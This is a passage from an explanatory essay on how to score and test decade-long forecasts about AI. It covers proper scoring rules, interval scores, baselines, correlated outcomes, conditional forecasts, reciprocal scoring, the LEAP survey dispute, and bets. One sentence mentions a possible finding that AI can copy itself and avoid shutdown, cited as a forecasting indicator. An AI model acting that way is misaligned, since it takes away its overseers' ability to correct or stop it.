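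The logarithmic score heavily penalizes overconfidence. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. Tetlock and colleagues could hardly have used this score for their nuclear forecasts, because 65% of the answers were zero.

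Brier scores from different publications may not be comparable. The software package scoringutils uses the version above, which runs from 0 to 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) adds the errors on both possible outcomes and reverses the sign, which turns the superforecasters' 0.95 into −1.91.

### Why these scores reward honesty

Scoring forecasters by the probability they put on whatever happened encourages them to exaggerate. Metaculus illustrates this with a question about whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. With the logarithmic score, the honest forecast averages −0.45, better than −0.54 for 5% or −0.50 for 30%.

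Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains even for an honest forecaster. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for dishonesty, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 30% but says 60% to get attention can expect a score 0.09 worse than if they had said 30%.

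Prizes can undo this. If only the best forecaster wins a prize, an extreme forecast may be worth making, because it improves the chance of coming first and coming last is no worse than coming second. Metaculus considers its prize formula essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, but questions about AI are rarely independent.

Forecasters can change their forecasts over ten years, so a scoring method must specify which ones count. Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, so each forecast counts for as long as it stood. On questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, only a "yes" can settle the question early, so a forecaster could game the average by starting near 100% and lowering the number later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early "yes" and the planned closing date as zero.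 It can also grade only the forecast that stood on one chosen date. This suits a test of hype better, because the test is meant to show what people expected in 2026, and an average would mix in what they had learned by 2035.

### Scoring a range

Gneiting and Raftery proposed an interval score that takes account of both how wide a range is and whether it contains the result. For a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile,

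score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better. If US output per hour grows by 3% a year from 2026 to 2031, the forecaster in the table, who gave a range of 0.9% to 3.8%, scores 2.9. An enthusiast who said 3.5% to 8% scores 4.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 9.5. Someone who cautiously gave a range of −5% to 15% scores 20, the worst of the three, even though that range contains the result.

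The multiplier of 10 makes honest percentiles the best strategy. Raising the top of the range by 0.1 points always adds 0.1 to the penalty for width, but removes 1 from the penalty for a miss if the result is higher still. At the true 90th percentile, the chance of that is one in ten, so the expected reduction is also 0.1 and the forecaster has no reason to move the top of the range.

The interval score doesn't grade the median forecast, so organizers can grade it separately by its distance from the result. They should use the absolute distance, because squaring it rewards forecasters for reporting their mean instead of their median. For quantities that could grow a hundredfold, such as time horizons, scoring the logarithms of the forecast and the result makes sense. Otherwise, one miss of several thousand hours could outweigh every other question.

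### Why every score needs a baseline

A Brier score means little until we know how a simple rule did on the same questions. If each event has a 5% chance of happening, anyone who always says 5% will average about 0.05, which looks excellent without that comparison.

Metaculus reports scores against a baseline of always saying 50%, but that baseline is easy to beat. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, only about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions end in "yes". Someone who knew only this and always said 30% would average a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

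Forecasters should write down the baseline, with its own range, on the same day as the forecasts, because once the results are known it is easy to pick a baseline that did badly. The choice of baseline can determine which forecasters look skillful. Karger and colleagues report that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect US growth of 2.0% a year over the medium run, while the median economist in their survey expected 2.5%. Measured against that 2.0% baseline, the economists will be closer only if growth exceeds 2.25%. For capability, the table uses the recent rise of 14 points a year as the baseline, because "no change" is too easy to beat.

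### Testing for hype

A Brier score doesn't show whether a group tends to expect too much or too little. Someone who gave a 20% chance to an event that happened expected too little, and someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that didn't happen expected too much, but both get a score of 0.64.

The simplest way to test whether a group's forecasts lean toward too much or too little AI is to count how many results show more AI than the group's median forecast. The organizers have to decide in advance what counts as "more AI" for each question. It might be a lower figure for participation, and it is an earlier date for a milestone. If the group has no bias, each result is like a coin toss, with an even chance of falling on either side of the median. Twenty independent tosses give 15 or more heads about 2% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation if 15 of 20 results showed more AI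 than the group's medians.

But AI results aren't independent tosses. One breakthrough in training could raise benchmark scores, adoption and productivity together, and one shortage of chips could hold them all back. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much weight as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions.

| Average correlation | Weight of 20 questions | Weight of 100 questions |
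|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, 20 questions provide about as much information as three independent ones. In a common statistical model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial), an unbiased group would see 15 or more of 20 results above its medians about 27% of the time, compared with 2% if the outcomes were independent. Adding 80 more questions of the same kind would hardly help. The 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody can estimate the true correlation well until results have come in from several separate periods.

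This limits what anyone can conclude in 2031. If 15 of 20 results are above the public's median forecasts, the public will have underhyped AI on most of those measures. But it won't follow that the public habitually underrates AI, or that everyone should raise their forecasts for 2036, because the 15 results may all reflect one mistake about one breakthrough.

Organizers can learn more from the test by choosing questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as questions about robots, drug approvals and legal work, and by reporting each subject separately. Metaculus reduces the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. Collecting new forecasts every year also helps, though less than it seems to, because forecasts made in 2026 and 2027 for 2031 cover mostly the same events.

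Counting also doesn't measure how large each miss is, so it helps to check how many results fall above the 90th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should have about two in 20.

### Learning before 2031

A forecaster can write down a value for each year on the way to 2031. For some measures, the forecaster can then use early results to calculate how much growth the remaining years need. If the median forecast is for output per hour to grow 2.0% a year and growth averages 1.5% in the first two years, it must average about 2.3% in the last three for the median to be right. Checkpoints for AI capability are less informative, because steady growth and growth that will soon level off look much the same at first.

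Conditional forecasts help separate mistakes about AI from mistakes about the economy. The forecaster might predict growth in output per hour of 1.6% a year if the top capability score in 2031 is below 220, 2.0% if it is between 220 and 260, and 2.9% if it is higher. Only the forecast for the range that occurs is graded. If the score is 280 and growth is 1.6%, the forecaster was wrong about what such AI would do for the economy. With numerical ranges, no one has to judge whether progress was "slow" or "rapid".

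In the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, the median economist's 80% range for growth up to 2030 was 1.2% to 5.5% a year if AI progress was rapid. Superforecasters gave 2.0% to 6.0%. If progress is rapid and growth reaches 8%, both groups will have been wrong about AI's economic effects. Wrong forecasts of AI progress couldn't explain the error, because both ranges already assume rapid progress.

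A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a condition is met, which may differ from what the condition would cause. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this with mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster might predict more deaths if a government imposes a mandate, even while believing that masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when deaths are rising. Similarly, a strong economy pays for more chips, so economic growth and AI capability could rise together even if AI did little for growth. For questions about a policy, Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged at first.

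The most useful early indicators are events to which enthusiasts and skeptics assign very different probabilities. Suppose enthusiasts see a 60% chance that total factor productivity will grow by more than 2% a year until 2031, and skeptics see a 10% chance. The odds in favor of the enthusiasts' view should rise sixfold if it happens and fall by a factor of 2.25 if it doesn't.

Indicators this good are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half worried about an AI catastrophe and half skeptical, spend eight weeks looking for them. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects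 and many of the usual capability milestones were even less useful. Several indicators together might do more, but the institute didn't know how correlated they were, so it couldn't add up their effects.

A disagreement about growth in 2036 may be easier to test than one about catastrophe in 2100, because people can track growth itself as it changes.

### When there is nothing to measure

Official figures can't show whether AI has been "transformative", or how fast the economy would have grown without it. To decide whether AI has been transformative, the organizers can name a panel of judges in advance. They should specify what evidence the judges will read, how many must agree, and who replaces a judge who dies or resigns. Forecasters then predict the panel's decision. As with the XPT's question about Bostrom, the forecasts are easy to grade but are partly forecasts of the judges' opinions.

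Judges in 2036 still won't know how the economy would have grown without AI. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. The organizers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to research the question carefully too.

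This can fail if people expect others to be lazy. If everyone thinks everyone else will write zero, writing zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this can't last if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard, the prize is large enough, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer. People may also ignore information that the other group is unlikely to have. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%.

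Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly offered some participants prizes for accuracy and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a third group's prizes didn't depend on their answers. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used five percentiles from each person, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the accuracy group. This measure deserves less weight because it adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the result, so people can score better by squeezing their percentiles together.

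*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants were predicting an expert panel, not another group that was trying to predict them. The experiment was therefore closer to a different method, in which a trusted forecast stands in for the truth. It also covered less than a month, far short of ten years.

A more serious weakness of reciprocal scoring for AI is that it can't correct a mistake both groups make. If two panels of superforecasters had each put the Olympiad result at 2.3%, both would have received perfect scores. The method gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can grade, but agreement between the groups is weak evidence that they are right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

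### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One LEAP question of this kind asked what percentage of the panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question asked about the share of panelists.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, then worked out why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is

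0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The expert's best answer is 36% if the institute grades the forecasts by squared error, as titotal reports that it does. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress could therefore sensibly answer 36% or 20%, and one who misread the question would answer 23%.

Nobody knows how many respondents misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages, but at least one superforecaster admitted to doing so. The institute has since corrected its report to describe the 23% as a share of panelists.

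The institute defended the question itself, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. It couldn't grade a direct forecast, but it can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens may still be good at predicting what other experts will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that, but replied that readers were especially likely to quote this question because few of the 18 covered AI progress in general.

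titotal's solution is to ask for both numbers. Respondents would first give their own probability of rapid progress, and then predict the panel's answer. The institute could grade the second number and tell readers what experts believe from the first. This would make a long survey slightly longer, but it seems clearly better than trying to infer one number from the other.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios, because even the "slow" one includes robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects much less than that can still choose "slow" as the best match, but their answer won't show how little they expect.

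### Bets and archives

To make a public bet, two people who disagree must settle on the terms, as Lee and Avent did, and each has a reason to look for loopholes in the other's wording. But the size of the stake is a poor guide to what people believe about the distant future.

*Scoring Rules* notes that judging forecasters by their profits discourages long-term forecasts. One reason is interest. Suppose two people each put $1,000 into an account that pays no interest, and the winner takes $2,000 in 2036. At 5% interest, either of them could have turned $1,000 into $1,629 by then without risk. The bet is therefore worth making only for someone at least 81% sure of winning, and a person who is 75% sure will refuse. The two could instead let the stakes earn interest or borrow the money, but with borrowed stakes the results depend heavily on the interest rate.

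Money won in a bet, like the payout on a long-term bond, is also worth less to the winner if AI has made everyone rich, and worth nothing if AI has killed everyone. If an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much after explosive growth as it would be without it, an even-odds bet on such growth is attractive only to someone more than 83% sure of winning. Betting odds will therefore tend to understate the chance of extreme outcomes.

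The two sides can partly avoid this by having the skeptic pay first. A skeptic might give a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist would repay $300 in 2036 if the world hasn't ended. The pessimist gets the money while it is useful, but the skeptic has to trust the pessimist, who expects to be dead by then, to save for the repayment.

For most people, then, the main stake in a ten-year forecast is their reputation, which is at risk only if they can't alter the record. A timestamped archive shows what a forecaster wrote and when. Unlike a bet, it requires no opponent or money, and it preserves the forecaster's probabilities, which a bet at even odds doesn't. But a timestamp proves only that a forecast existed by that date, so someone could archive 20 incompatible predictions in 2026 and publicize only the most accurate one in 2036. The forecaster should therefore publish the complete set of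 questions, percentiles and baselines at the start, and leave a copy with someone else who will keep it.
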